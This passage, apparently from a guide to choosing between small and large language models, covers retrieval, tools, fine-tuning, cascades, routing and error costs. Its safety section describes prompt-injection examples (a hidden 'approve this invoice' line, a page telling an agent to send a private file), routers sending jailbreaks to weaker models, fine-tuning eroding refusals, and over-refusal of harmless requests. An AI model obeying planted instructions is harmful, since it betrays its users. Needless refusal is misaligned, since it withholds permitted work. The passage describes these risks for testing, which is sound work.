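OpenBallast also ran more realistic tests. With a 470 MB file and a working lookup instead of hand-picked facts, the 2-billion-parameter model still beat the 12-billion-parameter model alone. Getting the same improvement from a larger model would take about 19 GB. In the hardest test, which *ballast t1* describes, Qwen3.5-9B answered 2,000 questions in its own words after a search through 37 million Wikipedia passages. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 33.2%, while a 12-billion-parameter model without retrieval scored 15.7%. Retrieval therefore improved accuracy far more than 3 billion extra parameters did, but two thirds of the answers were still wrong. The larger model wasn't tested with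 the same search, so this result doesn't show whether the gap between the two would shrink if both had retrieval.

Retrieval also made models more likely to invent answers to questions that have none. A system that uses it still needs testing for abstention.

### Whether small models can use what they find

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, argues that small models get little from retrieval even when the search succeeds. He asked three Qwen2.5 models questions from two standard sets, first alone and then with a passage containing the answer. He separated the questions that each model could already answer from those it couldn't. The net change in accuracy is

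(1 − k) × g − k × l,

where k is the share of questions the model already answers correctly, g is the share of the others that it gains, and l is the share of its correct answers that it loses.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already correct (k) | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Gained with an answer passage (g) | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Lost with an answer passage (l) | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
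| Net change with an answer passage | +4.0 points | +4.9 points | +4.2 points |
| Net change with an ordinary search | −1.6 points | −1.9 points | −2.9 points |

These figures probably make small models look worse than they are. The ordinary search covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and its top five results included a passage with the answer for 16% of questions. Few real systems would use such a poor collection. The marking was also strict, so a model got no credit for a correct answer in a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Counting such answers would raise the largest model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

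A more serious problem is that an "answer passage" only had to contain the words of the answer. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, one model replied that it couldn't tell from the context. Pandey counted this as a failure because the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber, but if the passage mentioned him for some other reason, the model was right that it couldn't tell. The collection held only about one article in 50, yet it had a matching passage for 76% of the questions, so many of the matches were probably incidental. Pandey found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages hardly changed the results, but the share of incidental matches could be much higher than 15%.

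In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) improved small models' results by retrieving from a much larger collection of web pages. They tested newer Qwen3 models as they increased the collection from 22 million to 264 million documents. The table gives the percentage of exact answers on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

| Documents | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
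|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 16.7 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 32.5 |
| 44 million | 19.5 | 28.3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| 264 million | 25.1 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |

The 4-billion-parameter model with 44 million documents beat the 8-billion-parameter model with 22 million. For someone whose hardware is fixed but whose document collection is growing, improving the collection may therefore be easier than running a larger model. With equal collections, the larger model always did better, although the gap between the smallest and largest models narrowed from 15.8 points to 12.6. Growing the collection beyond about five times its original size brought little further benefit.

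Ning and colleagues also measured how well models used the retrieved text. When the passages contained the answer to a question that a model couldn't answer alone, the best models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, got it right about 42% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model did worse, but this doesn't prove that mid-sized models use retrieved text better, because the questions that defeat a larger model are probably harder. The 42% result suggests that Pandey's 10–15% isn't a general limit for small models, especially since both studies required exact answers.

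Model size can still affect how well a model uses retrieved text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer each question, a stricter test than looking for the answer's words. When the text was sufficient, large models such as GPT-4o usually answered correctly, while smaller Mistral and Gemma models often gave a wrong answer or declined. Retrieval also made the large models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and some of the extra answers were wrong.

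Long or partly irrelevant passages seem to be a particular problem for small models. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that, in a system for answering questions about research papers, small models came close to larger ones when the search worked well, but noisy text hurt them more. Fine-tuning reduced this effect.

Retrieval can sometimes narrow the gap by hurting the larger model more than the smaller one. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Adding retrieved guidelines lowered the score on a health benchmark by 0.01 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter one. The larger model had probably learned most of the material already, so the passages were mainly a distraction. The assistant still uses retrieval because it lets a clinician check each claim against a cited guideline and brings in local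 rules.

A tester can find the weak point in a particular system by picking the right passage by hand for each of a few dozen questions and giving it to both models. If the small model then does as well as the large one, the search needs improving. If it still does much worse, a better search won't be enough.

### Calculators, code and search

A calculator removes arithmetic errors but doesn't help a model decide what to calculate. Suppose a small model sets up 80% of problems correctly and gets the arithmetic right in 90% of those, while the figures for a large model are 95% and 98%. The small model would solve 72% of the problems and the large one 93%. With a perfect calculator they would solve 80% and 95%, so the gap would shrink from 21 percentage points to 15.

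Real results are less regular. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for two open-weight models with and without tools. The Codeforces scores are ratings like those given to human competitors, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test and reasoning effort | 20B alone | 20B with tools | 120B alone | 120B with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, low | 37.1 | 57.5 | 50.4 | 72.9 |
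| AIME 2025, high | 91.7 | 98.7 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, high | 71.5 | 74.2 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, high | 10.9 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| Codeforces, low | 1366 | 1251 | 1595 | 1653 |

At low effort on AIME, tools added more than 20 points to each model's score and left the gap about the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, where looking things up can help, tools cut the gap from 4.0 points to 1.7. On Codeforces at low effort, the smaller, 20-billion-parameter model scored lower with tools than without them. Longer reasoning raised the smaller model's AIME score without tools by nearly 55 points, far more than tools did.

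The benefit of tools is also hard to separate from the benefit of training. In the results *AgentMath* (2025) collects, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scores 28.8% on AIME 2024, and a version trained to use code scores 43.1%. But DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, scores 40.0% without tools. The code-trained version and DeepScaleR are nearly level on AIME 2025, at 30.2% and 30.0%. Much of the apparent benefit of code may therefore come from the additional training. Another model of the same size, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B, scores 55.5% on AIME 2024 without tools.

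A model also has to call its tools reliably. Tau-Bench tests this by having the model handle simulated customers' requests while using a company's systems and following its rules. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 54.8% on the retail tasks and gpt-oss-120b scored 67.8%, a much larger gap than on mathematics at the same effort.

Poor setup can make even the larger model unreliable. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b regularly tried to use tools that nobody had defined, apparently because it had used them in training. Defining the tools in the developer's instructions, as OpenAI's guide recommends, didn't fix this, but defining them in the system message did. If a small model seems unable to use tools, the software may not be presenting them in the format the model learned, so the format is worth checking first.

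A tool can also fail because the model gives it bad input. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras, 2026) tested three small models on working out family relationships from short stories. The models could extract the relationships stated in a story and send them to a specialized network, which returned its best guess.

| | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
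|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 7.5 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| With the network's hint | 12.6 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| With the correct answer as a hint | 34.2 | 62.8 | 59.2 |

The hints added 4 to 6 points. The network itself was right 61% of the time when it received the true relationships, but only 25% when it received those a small model had extracted. A better tool would solve only part of the problem, because even when the hint was the correct answer, the models gave a different one in at least 37% of cases (last row).

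### Fine-tuning for one task

Fine-tuning suits repetitive work that is easy to illustrate with examples, such as sorting support requests or filling in a fixed form. It is a poor way to add many new facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, described earlier, models had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to store it efficiently. A document collection is much easier to update.

The most common low-cost method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin ones, A and B, whose product adds a correction:

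W′ = W + BA.

If W has 2,560 rows and columns, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 82,000 numbers, or 1.25% as many. This saves most of the memory that training needs beyond the model itself. The user can keep a separate B and A for each task, or add their product to W so that the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

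A tuned small model can sometimes match an untuned large one on its own task. Wizwand's *Open Question Answering on BGB (test)*, an automatically compiled leaderboard, lists Gemma 3 12B at 36.8% before tuning and 76.4% after, while GPT-5 scores 74.7% with minimal reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the listing doesn't show how closely the training questions resembled the test, and GPT-5 would probably do better with more reasoning. The choice of training data seems to matter a great deal, since one dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B from 39.2% to 59.2% and a more standard one lowered it to 37.6%.

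Fine-tuning can also help a model use facts it already has. *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* trained Qwen2.5 models on reasoning written by two much larger models, with relevant facts added from a database. The smaller models then answered factual questions noticeably more accurately in a single attempt. They probably learned to reason their way to facts they had already stored, as in the experiments on reasoning and recall described earlier, rather than memorizing many new ones.

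Fine-tuning may worsen performance on other tasks, and small models seem more at risk, as the *Scale or Reason?* experiments with mathematics-only training showed. LoRA doesn't rule out such losses, since its correction to the model's weights affects everything the model writes, not just its answers on the tuned task.

Losses can also appear within the task itself. Joren and colleagues trained a Mistral model on examples in which the answer was sometimes "I don't know". Some versions declined more often but also gave fewer correct answers. A tester should therefore run the same set of unrelated questions before and after tuning, and count correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

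### Repeated attempts need a way to recognize success

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. But the user has ten answers, of which about two are right, and choosing one at random gives a 20% chance of success, the same as a single attempt. The extra attempts help only if something can pick out a correct answer, such as software tests or a proof checker.

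An imperfect checker does much less for a weak model. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − p)).

An accepted answer has a 71% chance of being correct if the model is right 20% of the time, but only a 17% chance if the model is right 2% of the time. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct.

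A majority vote needs no checker, but it works only when the correct answer is the most common one. The claim-level voting described earlier helped VibeThinker-3B far more on competition mathematics than on GPQA Diamond.

The formula also gives the wrong result if it uses a model's average score as p for every question. Suppose a model never solves half the questions and solves each of the others on 40% of attempts. Its average is 20%, but ten attempts raise its score to only about 50%, not the 89% the formula gives, because repetition can't supply a fact or method that the model lacks.

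### Many small attempts or one large one

A small model uses less compute per attempt than a large one, so running it many times could be better than running the large one once. Snell and colleagues argued this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). In *Kinetics* (2025), Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues object that this and similar studies counted arithmetic but ignored the time hardware spends reading memory.

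The difference matters because a model rereads its cache for every new token. If the prompt is short, their estimate of the total cost is

N × [2PL + (r + I) × D × L²],

where N is the number of attempts, P the number of active parameters, L the length of each answer and D the size of the cache per token. The constant r depends on the model's design, and I is the amount of arithmetic that the hardware could do in the time it takes to read one unit of memory. Doubling the length of an answer doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

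Small models save much less on the second term because, as noted earlier, their caches aren't much smaller. By parameters alone, eight attempts by Qwen3-4B cost as much as one by Qwen3-32B. But a 30,000-token answer needs a cache of about 4.1 GB for the smaller model and 7.3 GB for the larger, so if reading the cache is the main cost, the budget for one attempt by the larger model covers fewer than two by the smaller. Suppose the small model solves 30% of problems per try and the large one 60%. With a perfect checker, the small model would have a 94% chance of success in eight tries but only 51% in two, so the large model would be the better choice if the budget covered only two small-model tries.

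Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME and programming problems. Below about 14 billion parameters, using extra computing to run a larger model worked better than using it for longer reasoning or more attempts. The 14-billion-parameter model was more efficient than the 4-billion and 8-billion ones even when the target accuracy was below 40%. For the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the threshold was about 7 billion parameters. Choosing models this way reached the same accuracy with as little as a third of the computing needed when models were chosen by counting arithmetic alone.

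The experiments on repeated attempts assumed a perfect checker, which is the best case for sampling. Repeated attempts by a weak model would look even worse with a real checker.

Other assumptions favour the larger model. The calculation is for a busy data centre, where many requests share each read of the parameters. A single user on a laptop can't share these reads, but a small model has far fewer parameters to read. The threshold should therefore be lower on a laptop, where a model with 14 billion parameters may not fit in memory anyway. The result also depends on how models read their caches. When Sadhukhan and colleagues let them read only the most relevant parts, long answers and extra attempts needed far fewer resources, and accuracy on AIME rose by more than 60 points at some low budgets. Newer models with smaller caches, such as Qwen3.8 27B, should also gain more from repeated attempts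 than the models in this study.

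## Choosing a model, or a mix of sizes, for a given use

A small model that is cheap to run can still be expensive to use if someone has to find and fix its mistakes. A sensible way to choose is to describe the task first, then rule out models that break a hard limit, test the rest on real cases, estimate what their errors would cost, and repeat the test when the models change.

### From a task to a shortlist

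A task description is specific enough to test if two people can use it to agree on whether a reply passes. "Draft a reply to a refund request from the order record, without promising anything the refund policy forbids" meets that standard, while "Answer customer emails" is too vague. The more specific description also shows which abilities matter. The model has to follow rules closely, but weak recall should do little harm because the order record and the policy supply the facts.

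Hard limits come next, since a high score can't make up for breaking one. For example, a rule against sending data elsewhere excludes outside services before any testing. A limit on delay should cover the time to finish an answer, including any reasoning. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimated response times of 262 seconds for a Qwen3 reasoning model and 32 seconds for GLM-4.6 on a customer-service test where the two had similar accuracy and cost.

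Public scores can then cut the list to a few candidates. In November 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B (306) and Qwen3.8 27B (303) had the highest Progress Index scores that Artificial Analysis listed for models of 4 to 40 billion parameters. Someone who can run a 30-billion-parameter model could start by testing those two, along with K2 Horizon 7B (263) to see whether a much smaller model is enough.

Public scores are a poor basis for the final choice because their mix of tasks may differ greatly from the user's and can change within days. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists new versions of the Intelligence Index on September 4 and September 7, 2026, and the second replaced a banking test with one on office workflows. Scores on single tests can be a better guide, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes separate ones for legal work and long medical documents.

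The final choice requires a test on the user's own cases, perhaps 200 past requests with agreed answers, including some rare and awkward ones. Keeping this set makes the test easy to repeat when a maker updates a hosted model, a better small model appears, or the user changes the prompt or quantization. New failures from daily use belong in the set too.

### Pricing the errors

A simple rule combines price and accuracy:

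expected cost = running cost + error rate × cost of an error.

Suppose a small model is right 80% of the time at $0.01 per request and a large one 90% of the time at $0.10. The large model costs $0.09 more per request and makes 10 fewer errors per 100 requests, so it is cheaper overall once an error costs more than $0.09 / 0.10 = $0.90. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends two minutes fixing each error, an error costs $1.

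The threshold is uncertain because the error rates are estimates. If the two models disagree on 20% of 200 test cases, the 95% margin on the 10-point gap is about 6 points, so the threshold could be anywhere from $0.56 to $2.25. The choice is clear if an error costs $20 but not if it costs $1. Errors also differ in cost, so it is better to price each kind, such as a misspelled name or a wrong payment, separately and add the results.

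Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add a price for each second of delay and each question that the model declines. They also estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis. They start from an average malpractice payment of about $500,000 and assume one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of them over genuine errors, and one error per 100 diagnoses. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then

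(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100),

or about 1 in 1,500, so an error costs $333 on average. This covers only malpractice payments. It leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the full cost is probably much higher.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model, because even reasoning models cost only $0.01 to $0.10 per question. This is good advice when an error costs dollars and the larger model makes clearly fewer errors. But if both models make equally many errors, the cheaper one is the better choice, whatever an error costs. Long agent tasks can also cost far more than $0.10.

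### Cascades and confident mistakes

In a cascade, the small model answers every request, and those with doubtful answers go to the large model. If the small model costs 1 unit per request, the large model costs 10, and 30% of requests go to the large model, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per request. If the small model is right on 95% of the requests it keeps and the large model is right on 85% of the rest, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 85% = 92%.

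This works only if the small model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the small model alone gets 80% of all requests right and the large one 93.4%. If the small model's confidence is just as high on wrong answers, the requests it passes to the large model are effectively a random 30%. The cost is still 4 units, but accuracy falls to about 84%. The table shows the expected cost per request if one unit is a cent.

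| Setup | Running cost | Accuracy | Expected cost if an error costs $2 | Expected cost if an error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | $0.01 | 80% | $0.41 | $2.01 |
| Cascade, useful confidence | $0.04 | 92% | $0.20 | $0.84 |
| Cascade, useless confidence | $0.04 | 84% | $0.36 | $1.64 |
| Large model alone | $0.10 | 93.4% | $0.23 | $0.76 |

The good cascade is the best choice until an error costs more than about $4.30, when the large model alone becomes cheaper. The large model becomes cheaper than the bad cascade when an error costs about $0.64.

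Zellinger and Thomson give a formula for a cascade's error rate:

(1 − d)·e_S + d·e_L + Cov(D, E_L) − Cov(D, E_S),

where d is the share of requests passed on, and e_S and e_L are the two models' error rates over all requests. D is 1 when the small model passes a request on, and E_S and E_L are 1 when the small and large models are wrong. The first two terms give the result of passing on requests at random. The last term measures how well the cascade picks out the small model's errors. In the example, the four terms are 0.14, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.105, which gives an error rate of 8%. If the small model were more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, the last covariance would be negative and the cascade could do worse than chance.

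One study tested three cascades on the hardest problems in MATH, each with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the stronger model. The weaker model checked its own answer to produce a confidence score. When delay carried no cost, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10. When delay was priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $1,000, because Qwen3 reasons at length and the weaker models answered faster.

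One cascade, which began with Llama 3.1 405B, did much better than the others and beat Qwen3 alone when an error cost up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than Llama 3.3 70B but better at detecting its own mistakes. It also graded all the answers, which may have made its self-checking look better than it was, although Zellinger and Thomson think this effect was limited. None of the models was small, so the thresholds may not carry over to a 4-billion-parameter model. Still, the most accurate small model isn't necessarily the best first stage of a cascade. A tester should set the confidence threshold on half of the cases, then use the other half to measure the answers that the first model keeps.

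### Routers and the best single model

A router chooses between the small and large model before either has answered. This avoids the cost of running both, but the choice is based on the request alone, whereas a cascade runs the small model first and can also use its answer to decide whether to run the large one.

FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early cascade that tries models from small to large. RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024) trains a router on data about which of two models' answers people prefer.

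Later comparisons have been less encouraging than the papers that introduced such methods. *RouterArena* (2025) tested 12 routers and found that none was best overall. Commercial routers tended to be more accurate but much more expensive, and routers generally used cheap models too rarely.

Li and colleagues tested routers that chose among 13 leading models for each query, and compared them on ten test sets with using only GPT-5, the best single model. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. FrugalGPT and another two-model method did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from a different set of models, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

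*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of 0.22 points. One of those five just looks up the most similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them. Yet choosing the best model for every request would have scored 11 to 29 points more than the best router.

Most of that shortfall came from requests that few models could answer. On one benchmark, these made up 14% of requests but accounted for 65% of the shortfall. The routers had mainly learned which models are best on average, so they missed the cases where a usually weaker model was right. Ten times as much training data, larger networks for processing the requests and further fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's answer, which would make them more like cascades.

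A company with one small and one large model may get most of the benefit from a fixed rule, such as sending form-filling to the small model and contract questions to the large one. In Li and colleagues' tests of 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each, the best routers did about as well as choosing one model for each test set. If a fixed rule isn't enough, the similar-requests method is a good next step. The answers in its records must be marked reliably, and *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that language-model judges are too unreliable on knowledge questions to be the only evidence of which model is good enough.

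### How many requests a local model can answer

The possible savings depend on how many requests the smaller model can handle. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested this for local models on about a million single questions, half from real ChatGPT conversations and most of the rest from a set of reasoning problems. They counted a model as local if it had up to 20 billion active parameters.

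The best local model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% successfully, compared with 23.2% for the best one from 2023. But it has about 120 billion total parameters and needs a computer with a lot of memory. Among models with few total parameters, Qwen3-14B scored 60.0% and Qwen3-4B 49.6%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report a figure of 88.7%, which counts a question as answered if any of more than 20 local models got it right. This figure assumes a perfect router and includes lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently at a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models' guesses overlap, so the effect is smaller, but no deployed system could pick out the lucky guess.

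The best local model had a success rate of 88.9% on chat and 64.9% on reasoning. A chat answer counted as a success if a judge rated it at least as good as Qwen3-235B's answer, which is a lower bar than matching the best closed models. Even with a perfect choice among local models, the success rate was only about 60% on questions in technical fields such as architecture and engineering.

They then simulated a day of 80.2 million requests, divided between four small models on Apple computers and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A perfect router cut costs by 73.8%, one that was 80% accurate by 59.0%, and one that was 60% accurate by 44.5%. The imperfect routers' savings are close to their accuracy times the perfect router's saving, because the simulation sends every misrouted request to the large model. A real router also sends some requests to a small model that gets them wrong, and it has no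 signal to retry them. The error-cost rule should therefore include those mistakes before anyone relies on the savings.

### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should do most of the work inside AI agents. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters.

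Belcak and colleagues mainly argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a language model can do. It may make thousands of similar calls to extract a date, choose a tool or fill in a form. A developer can fine-tune a small model for one such job in a few hours, using the agent's logs as training examples. The fine-tuning can also teach the model the exact output format that the surrounding software expects. They add that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They would keep large models for open conversation and general reasoning.

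A larger model of the same generation may understand language better, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and extra reasoning can make up the difference, and that agents break problems into steps too simple for broader understanding to matter. Their argument is convincing for form-filling, but less so when the hard part is deciding which steps to take. Much of their evidence also compares newer small models with older large ones.

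Belcak and colleagues concede that a specialized model is harder to keep in constant use than a general one shared by many customers, and that a company running its own models has to pay for staff and equipment. They accept that whether a small model is cheaper varies from case to case, and that "the jury is still out". Large mixture-of-experts (MoE) models further weaken the cost argument for small models, since some use fewer active parameters per token than a dense 7-billion-parameter model. Belcak and colleagues also accept that large models have a head start in infrastructure and habit, which might never disappear.

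A developer can switch an agent from a large model to small ones one job at a time, and stop if tests show that performance has dropped. The developer first records the agent's calls, removes private data and groups similar calls, then fine-tunes a small model on each suitable group, using roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models by default, with large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and combining long documents.

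### Safety checks that capability scores leave out

A model can do well on every capability test and still help with dangerous requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones of the same type. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones, but a model that refused everything would still lose points. One of the tests uses common tricks for getting around refusals.

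The index runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, whereas closed models keep whatever protection their makers' services provide. This setup fairly represents what a determined attacker would face. A company that deploys an open model has to add any filter itself.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests need separate checks. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two across 21 models. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

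Models of the same size can refuse at different rates depending on their safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested the same safety-training methods on smaller and larger models within the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, from 2 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, training on replies that state a refusal led to more refusals of harmless requests, while training only on the reasons for refusing led to the fewest such refusals and kept safety about the same.

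A small model can also look safe because it doesn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined answers to harmful requests in several languages when the model hadn't used a tool. Two models with 27 to 31 billion parameters refused about 97% of the time. Models with 3 to 14 billion refused only 65.5% of the time in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole, and many of their other answers showed that they had misunderstood the request. These models could become more dangerous after training that improves their Lao. The larger models weren't always safe either. Gemma 4 31B directly answered up to 24.5% of harmful requests, most often in Igbo.

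Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained seven chat models with LoRA on ordinary instructions and answers. One such dataset, Alpaca, weakened refusals in all 21 runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Data for a single narrow task mostly had little effect, but GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, raised one 13-billion-parameter model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

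Deployers who follow Belcak and colleagues' advice to fine-tune many small models therefore have to test safety repeatedly. They have to test the exact files that will go into use, not just one model per dataset, because runs that differed only in their random seed gave compliance rates up to 26 points apart. Filtering the training data may help. In *DataShield* (2026), models trained on the 1,000 examples that its method rated least risky refused more reliably than before.

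Misleading input is a separate risk. A supplier could hide the words "approve this invoice" in a document, or a web page could contain an instruction for an agent to send a private file to the site. The Safety Index doesn't yet cover malicious tool calls, so a deployer should plant such instructions in test documents, along with some plain falsehoods, and count how often each model acts on them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. It compares open models with closed ones, not small with large, but most small models that a company can run itself are open.

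Routing requests between small and large models can add a safety weakness. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes evidence that some routers choose a model by the request's broad category, and so send jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models. The small model therefore has to pass the safety tests on its own, even if the large one handles most difficult requests.

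### Extracting data from documents

Suppose a company wants to extract 15 details from each supplier invoice. A fine-tuned small model is a natural first candidate because the invoice contains the facts the model needs, the task is repetitive, and past invoices provide training examples. The model can also run on the company's own machines, so the invoices can stay there.

The test should count whole invoices as well as single details. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of details right gets all 15 right on 86% of invoices, and one that gets 97% right manages 63%. A test from Artificial Analysis called AA-Paperclip works in this way, with 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers and 15 answers for each. It gives each document a score of

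50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where p is the model's stated probability of being right, and c is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. A wrong answer scores 9.5 at 90% confidence and 45.5 at 30%. The score therefore rewards the kind of confidence that tells a company when to pass an invoice on.

Suppose the small model costs $0.001 per invoice, the large one $0.01, and a person $0.50 to check one. If both let through the same small number of errors, the small model's saving of $0.009 per invoice covers checking an extra 1.8% of all invoices. If the small model sends 12% of invoices to a person and the large one 8%, the large one is cheaper overall. For this job, the quality of the confidence signal matters far more than the price per token, though privacy may rule out a hosted model.

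### Medical questions without search

If a clinic wants a model to answer medical questions without looking anything up, the model has to rely on knowledge stored in its parameters. Size matters most for this kind of knowledge, so a strong reasoning score is weak evidence that the model will answer well.

The table uses Zellinger and Thomson's figure of $333 per error and assumes that referring a question to a doctor costs $30. At those prices, a model should answer only when it is more than 91% likely to be right. The cost of running a model is too small to matter. The accuracy figures are invented for illustration.

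| Approach | Questions answered | Accuracy of answers | Expected cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, answers everything | 100% | 65% | $117 |
| Large model, answers everything | 100% | 85% | $50 |
| Small model, declines when unsure | 50% | 90% | $32 |
| No model, doctor answers everything | – | – | $30 |
| Large model, declines when unsure | 80% | 95% | $19 |

In this example, a small model that is good at declining questions it would likely get wrong beats a large one that always answers, so size isn't the only thing that matters. But the small model is still slightly worse than no model at all. If the clinic can't run or reach a large model, it would do better to give the small one a set of guidelines to search, or to limit it to tasks such as rewording a doctor's advice.

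### A long coding task

Fixing a bug in a large program takes many steps, and errors add up along the way, so a larger model is the safer starting point. But a cascade is also attractive, because software tests can reject a bad attempt without relying on the model's confidence.

Suppose a small model solves 30% of tasks at $0.50 per attempt, and a large one solves 60%, including every task the small one solves, at $5 per attempt. If the tests catch every failure, trying the small model first and using the large one only when it fails costs $0.50 + 0.7 × $5 = $4 per task instead of $5, with the same success rate. This saves money whenever the small model's success rate is higher than its price divided by the large model's, here 10%.

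Real tests miss some bugs. If they pass 10% of incorrect attempts, the large model alone lets through 4 bad changes per 100 tasks and the cascade about 10.6. The cascade then saves about $1.35 per task, so it is worthwhile only if a bad change costs less than about $20. A half-hour delay from a failed attempt matters little overnight, but it costs much more than $1 if a programmer is waiting.

It may work better to mix sizes by role, with a large model planning the change and reviewing the result while small ones search files, summarize logs or write routine tests. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives an extreme example of using small models on a task that splits into very small steps. It estimated the cost of solving a puzzle of about a million moves by taking a vote among a model's repeated answers for each move. The cheapest choice was gpt-4.1-mini, ahead of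 both a model with a lower price per token and one with fewer errors per step, and gpt-oss-20b was the best open-weight option. Voting works there because the model is right more than half the time on every step. The work of fixing a bug in unfamiliar code is seldom already divided into such steps, and dividing it is better left to the larger model.
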